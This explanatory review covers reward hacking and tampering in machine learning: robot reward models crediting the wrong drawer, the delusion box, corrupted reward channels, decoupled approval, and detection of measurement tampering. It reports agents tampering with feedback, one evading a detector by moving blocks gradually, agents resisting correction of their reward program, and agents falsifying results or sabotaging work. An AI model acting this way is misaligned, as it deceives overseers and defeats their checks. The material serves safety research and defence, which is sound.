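In the main CriticHack experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at its task but pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres. They took these measurements from the simulator, which the reward models could not access.

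The base policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts in each training run, and tested the results on 512 fixed starting conditions. For the main Robometer reward, they gave the model eight frames from each attempt and used its estimated probability of success at the last frame. The changes are in percentage points:

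| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The completion signal raised success but did not clearly change wrong-object failures, where the change was 1.6 points with a margin of error of 3.6. The Robometer and completion figures each average five training runs, and success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern. The task, base policy and training method were the same throughout, so these results are strong evidence that the reward caused the difference.

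The published recipe did no better, even though it ends an attempt once Robometer detects success. In a related set of drawer attempts, the detector signalled success in 89 per cent of failures involving the wrong object, but in only 73 per cent of real successes.

The researchers then ran the policies on a physical robot without further training. Each row covers 120 trials, and for the trained policies these are split equally between three training runs:

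| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Judged by success rate alone, Robometer training would have looked like an improvement.

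### Why the accuracy check passed

The other common check is whether the reward model scores successes above failures. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 across the base policy's 512 attempts, but only 0.539, barely better than guessing, when the comparison included only successes and wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17 per cent) involved the wrong drawer. In the rest the robot mostly made little progress, and Robometer separated these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914:

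0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. In a second study, with another base policy and drawer layout, Robometer usually did score wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.37 between them, and the overall AUROC was still 0.81.

To find out what Robometer responded to, the researchers rescored existing videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores for every outcome fell to about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while the wrong-object failures, in which it had opened the top drawer, averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently recognised the kind of task but did not connect the instruction to the right drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

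### Why both outcomes became more common

The exponential formula for training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each outcome's share by e^(score/β) and rescales, explains why success and wrong-object failures can rise together. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer in 20 per cent of attempts, the wrong one in 15 per cent and neither in 65 per cent, and that every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score:

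| | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Base policy | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| β = 0.5 | 38% | 26% | 37% |
| β = 0.1 | 68% | 31% | 1% |

For β = 0.5, the three products are 0.20 × e^1.6 = 0.99, 0.15 × e^1.5 = 0.67 and 0.65 × e^0.4 = 0.97. Dividing each by their sum, 2.63, gives the shares in the table. Every success has a higher invented score than every failure, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. The share of attempts on the wrong drawer still doubles, because openings of both the right and the wrong drawer replace attempts that achieve nothing.

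When β is large, e^(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β. Each outcome's share is then multiplied by roughly:

1 + (outcome's average score − average score of all attempts) / β

Under gentle optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the overall average, which is 0.40 in this example, even if it scores lower than success. In the main drawer experiment, Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts.

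Strong optimisation favours the outcomes with the highest scores. If the wrong drawer scored 0.85 in the example, success would peak at about 48 per cent and then fall towards zero as β shrank. Luo and colleagues saw a similar fall in a simpler set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed random-noise sequences from which the policy generated its movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Measuring the success rate would reveal such a drop.

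### Predicting the failure before training

The formula needs only attempts by the base policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before they trained anything. They used a second task, in which a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The base policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores of these two outcomes, rather than between the decoy's score and the average of all attempts.

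Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers predicted that training would make the policy stack the wrong cube more often if a decoy of nearly the same red as the target was in the second position, but not if the two cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase if the target stayed in the first position and training used both the near-red decoy and a blue one, because Robometer scored the blue decoy much lower and the policy chose one position for both decoy colours.

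| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, training on the simulator's record of true success eliminated wrong-object stacks, so the task itself was learnable. In the other two, Robometer training raised success to 88 and 84 per cent. When the two red cubes changed places, Robometer's preference for the second position happened to favour the correct cube, so success there does not mean that it could tell them apart. A developer who tested only that placement would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

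The same reasoning gives a check that developers can run before training:

1. Run the base policy, between 120 and 512 times in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Reject or repair the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

The check was correct in all nine of the researchers' main simulated studies, and in seven of those the researchers made the prediction before training. It would also have given a warning on the physical robot, where Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for the base policy's wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all of that policy's attempts. When there is no simulator, people can label the attempts from video, since there are only a few hundred to label, compared with 5,040 in one training run.

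However, all nine studies come from one team and cover only two tasks. The check also requires someone to suspect a particular kind of failure in advance and know which attempts it would replace. The failure must already occur in the base policy's attempts. If the robot had never put its hand in front of the camera, there would be no such attempts to score, but training could still produce that behaviour. New behaviour also makes the size of the effect hard to predict. For the main drawer policy, reweighting the base policy's attempts predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-object failures, while training produced a 10.2-point increase over all eight Robometer runs.

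### Re-rendering and other repairs

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer back in its starting position.

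In the stacking placement where failures had risen to 69 per cent, three training runs on this reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, close to the results for the completion signal. On the physical robot, wrong-object failures were 10.8 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent after ordinary Robometer training, with similar success.

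Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, made the robot worse. In 85 of the base policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer. Training on this rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering requires a simulator in which objects can be moved back, and it hides any harm the robot does to the objects that are reset. If a robot knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new frames would show the glass upright, and the reward would not discourage the accident. The method suits a reward model that gives credit for the wrong object, but a task with fragile surroundings would need a separate penalty for damage.

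Another option is to train a small classifier on attempts labelled with their true outcomes. In the second drawer study, a classifier trained on 384 such attempts raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's brought no clear further gain, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the labels.

Gumbsch and colleagues instead rewrote the instruction given to the reward model, using between 3 and 10 demonstrations. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers scored each one as follows:

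share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The small weight makes false reports of success count far more than missed successes. It also lets a wording that makes the model always answer "no" score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Once the search had found such a wording, it rarely moved on to a better one, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. The new instructions improved robot learning in simulation and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot.

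This method probably offers little protection against wrong-object failures. Its unfinished clips are successful demonstrations cut short, so they never show a robot completing the wrong task. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of this to reward models' training data. Robometer's training already included videos paired with instructions for other tasks, but a model can reject many of those pairs without learning which of two drawers an instruction refers to.

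## Systems that alter their own measurements

Even a reward model that never confuses two drawers will give the wrong reward if the policy controls the images the model receives. A policy can earn reward without succeeding at its task in three ways, each needing a different fix. It can exploit a blind spot, as the robot hand did by hovering between the camera and the object. It can change what a sensor reads, as the greenhouse heater does when it warms only the air around the thermometer. Or it can change the program that turns readings into reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable game-playing system could in principle use it to set its own score.

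Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for distinguishing tampering with a reading from exploiting a blind spot. A system tampers with a reading if it changes how the reading relates to the things that matter for the task, beyond the range the designers intended. Turning a camera to look elsewhere is within that range. Taping a photograph of a finished job over the lens is tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The rule depends on the designers' intentions, so examining the equipment alone is not enough to apply it.

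### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, reduced the problem of changed readings to a simple model. At each step an agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program d. The world responds with an observation oᵉ, and the program rewrites it before it reaches the agent:

o = d(oᵉ)

Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At first the box leaves them unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use it, assuming each had unlimited computing power and enough experience to suspect that the box exists.

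A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it gives the box's existence a probability p and expects an average reward of r̄ from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is then worth at least p per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will use the box once:

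p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the system switches by the time it is 67 per cent sure of the box. If honest work earns 0.9, it switches by the time it is 91 per cent sure.

An agent with a goal defined by its observations programs the box to show that the goal has been achieved. An agent that tries to predict its next observation programs it to produce monotonous observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself. This has limited practical use, since few growers want a controller that aims only to learn.

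Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can overwrite. Under simplified conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, because once the box supplies the maximum reward, only a change to the agent's code can interrupt that reward.

### Why reward data alone cannot expose a corrupted reward

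Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, covered sensor faults, software bugs and deliberate tampering with one definition. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward = Cₛ(true reward)

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) models the reward sensor as a function C that takes the true reward and returns the reward the agent observes. If the sensor is reliable, C leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The paper measures a policy's performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the policy earns than the best policy chosen with full knowledge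 of the facts.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. Two worlds fit these observations:

| | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor works | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking cakes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The robot cannot learn which world it is in from more experience, because both produce the same data. It loses 0.4 per step if it always showers in the mirror world or always bakes when the sensor works. Tossing a coin to choose loses 0.2 per step on average in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

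The general theorem assumes that any true reward function and any corruption are possible. Every world then has a mirror world with the same observations, in which each true reward is 1 minus the original. Any policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The problem remains even if corruption is assumed to be rare. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments with at most two corrupt states in which a standard agent and an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one both lose nearly everything. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both can lose 0.99 per step on average. In a small simulation, one square had a true reward of 0.9, and another showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm ended with an average observed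 reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of less than 0.01.

### Independent sources of reward information

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has to collect all its evidence about the shower's reward there. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can overcome this problem if it can also learn about a state from other states and only a limited number of states are corrupt. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether it should stand in the shower. Without a limit on corruption, the impossibility result still holds because the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state provides the same false evidence about rewards.

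If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at most two give a wrong value and at least three give the correct one. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then shrinks to zero.

The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state and that the corruption depends on where the agent is, not on the state it asks about. The second assumption fails if everyone wrongly believes that robots should stand in showers, because five people in five rooms would all give the same wrong answer. Similarly, a second thermometer counts as an independent source only if the heater cannot warm it without warming the room. The proof also assumes that the corruption function stays fixed, and Everitt and colleagues left open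 what happens when the agent's actions can change it.

### Incentives in causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows which of a system's actions can affect its reward, and by what route. If the greenhouse controller could also write to the memory that holds its reward program, its diagram would include these paths:

heater → air in the house → thermometer → reward

heater → air around the thermometer → thermometer → reward

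memory command → reward program → reward

According to Everitt and colleagues' 2019 analysis, a system can have an incentive to influence only things that lie on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. The growers want the controller to earn reward by warming the house, but the diagram also has paths through the pocket of air and the reward program. An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists.

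One way to remove the path through the reward program is to judge plans with the current program. Let θₜ be the program in force at step t, and R(sₜ; θₜ) the reward it gives to state sₜ. A standard agent that plans at step 0 maximises:

R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + …

It can raise this total by changing the later programs. The alternative is to maximise:

R(s₁; θ₀) + R(s₂; θ₀) + R(s₃; θ₀) + …

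Rewriting the program tomorrow no longer raises the score directly, because today's program judges every future state.

Everitt and colleagues compare designs in a grid world where an agent should collect diamonds, but its program rewards rocks by mistake. Meeting the user corrects the program, and two special squares let the agent change the rewards itself. A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both. The alternatives behave differently:

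| Design | Behaviour | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge plans with the current program, allowing for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | The program affects the world only through the agent's actions, scores only the state of the world and gives no information about future states |
| Judge plans with the current program, ignoring later changes to it | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds | The program affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only the state of the world |
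| Infer the intended goal from what the user provides | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds | The designer has correctly described how the user's data relate to the goal, even after tampering |
| Use the program the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Collects diamonds | The agent can predict what the user would have done |

An agent that takes into account later changes to its scoring program avoids the user, because a corrected program would stop it from collecting rocks and so lower its score under the current program. An agent that ignores later changes doesn't have this reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to protect the program from accidents. The two designs that learn from the user still give the agent an incentive to gather information, which it could do harmfully, for example by forcibly interrogating the user.

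Judging plans with the current scoring program does not stop an agent from altering its sensor readings. If the program scores the thermometer's reading, a plan to warm only the thermometer still gets the highest score. One proposed remedy is to score the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. A self-driving car that triggers a bug in its GPS receiver may appear to have arrived, but it gets no reward if its model of the world shows that it has not moved.

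This works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the reward program interprets them correctly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts the need for an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways anyway. For instance, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may fire it while trying to dry their hair. That is a fair point about gross errors, but a model can predict everything its sensors report and still miss what they do not measure. A greenhouse model trained only to predict one thermometer need not represent the temperature at the far benches unless some future reading could reveal it.

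### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) separates the feedback on an action from that action's effects. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one, and a supervisor scores the other. Training uses only this score and does not add up later rewards, because it treats the score as a judgement of all the action's consequences.

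Suppose the correct score is 1 for heating without tampering and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. If the supervisor scores the action just taken, tampering gets 10 and heating gets 1. Now suppose the policy independently samples one action to take and another to ask the supervisor about, and the action it takes is tampering half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the score for either action, so heating averages 6 and tampering averages 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1.

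The same cancellation occurs in the formula for the average training update. Let k be the action the policy asks about, δ(k) its true score, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the change to the policy that makes k more likely:

E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The last term separates into two averages because k is independent of the action taken. E[g(k)] is zero because the probabilities of all actions must still add up to 1, so tampering does not change the average update.

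The argument assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the supervisor's answer for every action. If tampering could make those answers favour one action, the error would not cancel out. The supervisor must also know enough to judge an action's long-term consequences before it is taken.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, and agents could push the blocks:

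| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval without adding up later rewards, and decoupling removed most of the tampering that remained. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment did not test whether people could give good enough scores.

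The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that was not trained against it. The agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

### Whether training on reward makes a system want reward

These analyses describe what would raise a system's reward, which may differ from what a trained policy pursues. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy, but the policy may contain no representation of reward. If the greenhouse controller never happens to warm only the thermometer during training, reward cannot reinforce that behaviour, however well it would have scored. In CoinRun, the policy rewarded for collecting coins learned to run to the end of the level. Other systems trained by reward may likewise learn habits or goals that coincided with reward in training, without ever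 learning to pursue reward itself.

Experiments by Uesato and colleagues provide some support for the view that feedback alone does not determine what a system learns. They trained two versions of an algorithm on the same feedback, one of which corrected for how often the policy asked about each action, and the two converged on different behaviour. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered with the blocks that encoded their feedback when they came across them on the way to apples, but did not go looking for them.

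However, a policy can learn to tamper without having reward as its goal. If it stumbles on tampering during training and the reward rises, training can reinforce the behaviour like any other. The sceptical argument is stronger for tampering that never occurred in training, where the question is whether a capable system would work out for itself that it could tamper. On that question, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a July security evaluation seemed driven mainly to learn how they were scored.

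### Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering

If designers cannot remove the incentive to tamper, they can try to detect the false readings. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets to test whether a language model's own internal processing can reveal them. Each example has several measurements of one fact:

| Dataset | Fact to establish | Measurements | Training examples |
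|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a piece of Python code runs? | The vault's shine, hardness and printed description | 25,000 in each of 8 versions |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 3,825 |
| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition in a list of editing rules? | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | 5,313 |
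| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | The results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 |

In the vault dataset, for example, the code may replace the diamond with an equally hard rock and change the functions that report the vault's shine and contents. The measurements of hardness, shine and contents then all falsely indicate a diamond.

The training data have two parts. In the trusted part, which consists of simple cases such as programs of at most four lines, the measurements are always correct. In the untrusted part, some cases have measurements that all falsely indicate success, and the data do not label these cases. This setup imitates the situation of a developer who understands a system's early behaviour but not what it does after further training. The score is the detector's AUROC for distinguishing real successes from false ones.

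The simplest methods train a model on trusted cases alone, or train it to predict the measurements in all cases and hope that it is less confident about false successes. Most of the others start with a model that predicts the measurements and add a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations:

- Probing for evidence of tampering teaches the probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, which may be failed attempts at tampering.
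- "Dirtiness" probing teaches it to separate trusted successes from all apparent successes in the untrusted data, in the hope that false ones look stranger.
- Concept erasure removes the information that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains the probe on trusted cases.

Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the whole model but leaves out part of the untrusted data when teaching it to predict overall success. This is meant to stop the model from basing that prediction on signs of tampering.

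The researchers compared these methods with a probe trained on the true answers. On the vault dataset, four methods beat the simple ones, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to that probe. On the stories, the probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect. Probing for evidence of tampering did best among the other methods but was far from perfect. Some probes trained on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, ranking false successes above real ones. Probing for evidence also helped with text properties, but it still fell short of the probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method clearly improved on the simple ones.

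The differences may partly reflect how the researchers built the datasets. The text and function datasets contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, and the models predicted individual program tests poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the vault. More importantly, Roger and colleagues did not train any system to evade the detectors. Such training defeated the detector in the apple experiment.

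### Research from 2026 on false measurements

Newer probes can recognise falsehoods by AI agents, but how many they catch depends heavily on how many false alarms people will accept. In *AgentDecept (2026)*, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8 per cent of the episodes with falsification at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent on ordinary turns, but only 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Even these false-alarm rates are high for long tasks. If false alarms are independent, an honest agent that takes 50 turns has a 64 per cent chance of triggering at least one at the 2 per cent rate.

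*Telling FIBS (2026)* compared probes with other ways of detecting sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe for each agent flagged more steps after the sabotage began than did another AI model reading the agent's work, the agent monitoring itself, or the agent's own report. The probes worked much worse on the smallest model in each family, and they kept improving as the researchers added training data.

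AI agents seem much worse at noticing false data when they rely only on the data they receive. In *Distributed Denial of Science (2026)*, agents analysed datasets that people had deliberately falsified, and flagged the falsification in only 6.0 per cent of 450 runs. When they noticed anomalies, they tended to blame mistakes in the method, and they often invented explanations for surprising results.

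*Evaluation Blindness (2026)* calls a failure evaluation-blind if every measurement in use stays within its normal range. People discover such failures only when they add a new measurement, notice harm elsewhere, or examine the results directly.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems (2026)* proposes comparing a system's behaviour under test with its behaviour in ordinary use, as regulators did after they caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. It catalogues thirty documented cases in which a trigger switches an AI system's behaviour. Testers would vary one suspected trigger at a time and look for a sharp change in behaviour. Changes to unrelated inputs should have little effect. The comparison needs a reliable measurement outside the test, which regulators had because they could measure a car's emissions on the road.

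## Models that fit the training data for the wrong reason

A model can learn the wrong rule even if every sensor reading is accurate and every label is correct, because many rules may reach the same low average loss. If two rules give the same answers on the training data, the objective scores them equally, and testing on more data from the same source usually won't distinguish them. Which rule the model learns may then depend on arbitrary details, such as the random initial values of its parameters.

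D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. It has two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate:

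β − 1/D

In a simple epidemic model, early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day when β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30 per cent of the population will have the disease at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5 per cent.

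D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut is the best predictor in the data. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on ink that doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's sepsis model, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, only some of the top-scoring models use the shortcut, so avoiding it need not reduce accuracy.

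### Identical training with different random seeds

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They then ran the copies through stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Thirty copies of a larger model, pretrained on far more images, also differed by only 0.1 points on the ordinary test but by 1.9 points on low-contrast images.

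The medical results were similar. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not fully explain the greater variation. There was weaker evidence that copies of a model that classifies skin conditions differed in how well they performed on particular skin types.

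Another 15 models predicted acute kidney injury from the hospital records of American veterans. Doctors order extra blood tests, often outside the morning routine, for patients who need close monitoring, so the timing of a test can predict illness whatever its result. When the researchers shifted the times in the test data and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis, accuracy fell by different amounts for different models. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without timestamps did just as well on ordinary data.

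Averaging many copies may not help, because the average includes the copies that rely on shortcuts.

### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana University's network. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

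The difference between the hospitals accounted for much of the higher figure. The same network's AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. In nearly three-quarters of the positive-negative pairs used to calculate AUROC on the combined data, the positive case came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

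A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95 per cent certainty.

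Training a model for a single hospital may not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

To find out whether a pneumonia model would exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues put together five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Pneumonia affected 5 per cent of patients in every dataset, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided:

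| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the same two systems | AUROC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unequal the rates, the better the model did on the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about ±0.09. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than any single comparison.

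### COVID-19 detectors and marks outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several research teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this approach with positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH. Their model lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, as did a model tested with a stricter definition of a positive case.

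DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, highlighted the lungs but also the image edges and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. A second network, trained to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa, altered the lungs and often the markers.

The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray lowered the model's log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative image's odds by about a million. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray, where they usually appeared in the positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. As a control, random patches of the same size were swapped or moved 1,000 times,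 which almost always had a smaller effect. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the model used the features but not how much each one mattered overall.

Testing a model at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that relies on sex will keep part of its score. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

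### Braking because the brake light is on

Shortcuts can do more damage in systems that act, because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The policy may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

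Suppose an expert driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200, and a dashboard light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it matches the expert 99 per cent of the time. But a car that follows this rule and starts with the light off never brakes. Covering the dashboard would force the policy to use something else, such as a pedestrian in the road.

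Giving a policy more information can therefore make it worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two driving policies that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
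| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Anyone who chose between the two models by their accuracy on recorded driving would have picked the one that drove worse. De Haan and colleagues got the same result in Pong when they displayed the player's previous action on the screen.

Their remedy was to find out by experiment which inputs to ignore. They trained one policy with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act on any subset. They then ran it in the environment with different subsets and looked for the subset that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs.

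The method works less well when each input mixes causes with irrelevant information. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations, instead of running the policy and measuring its reward, helped on the simple tasks but not on Atari games. Testing flawed policies is also much safer in a game than in traffic.
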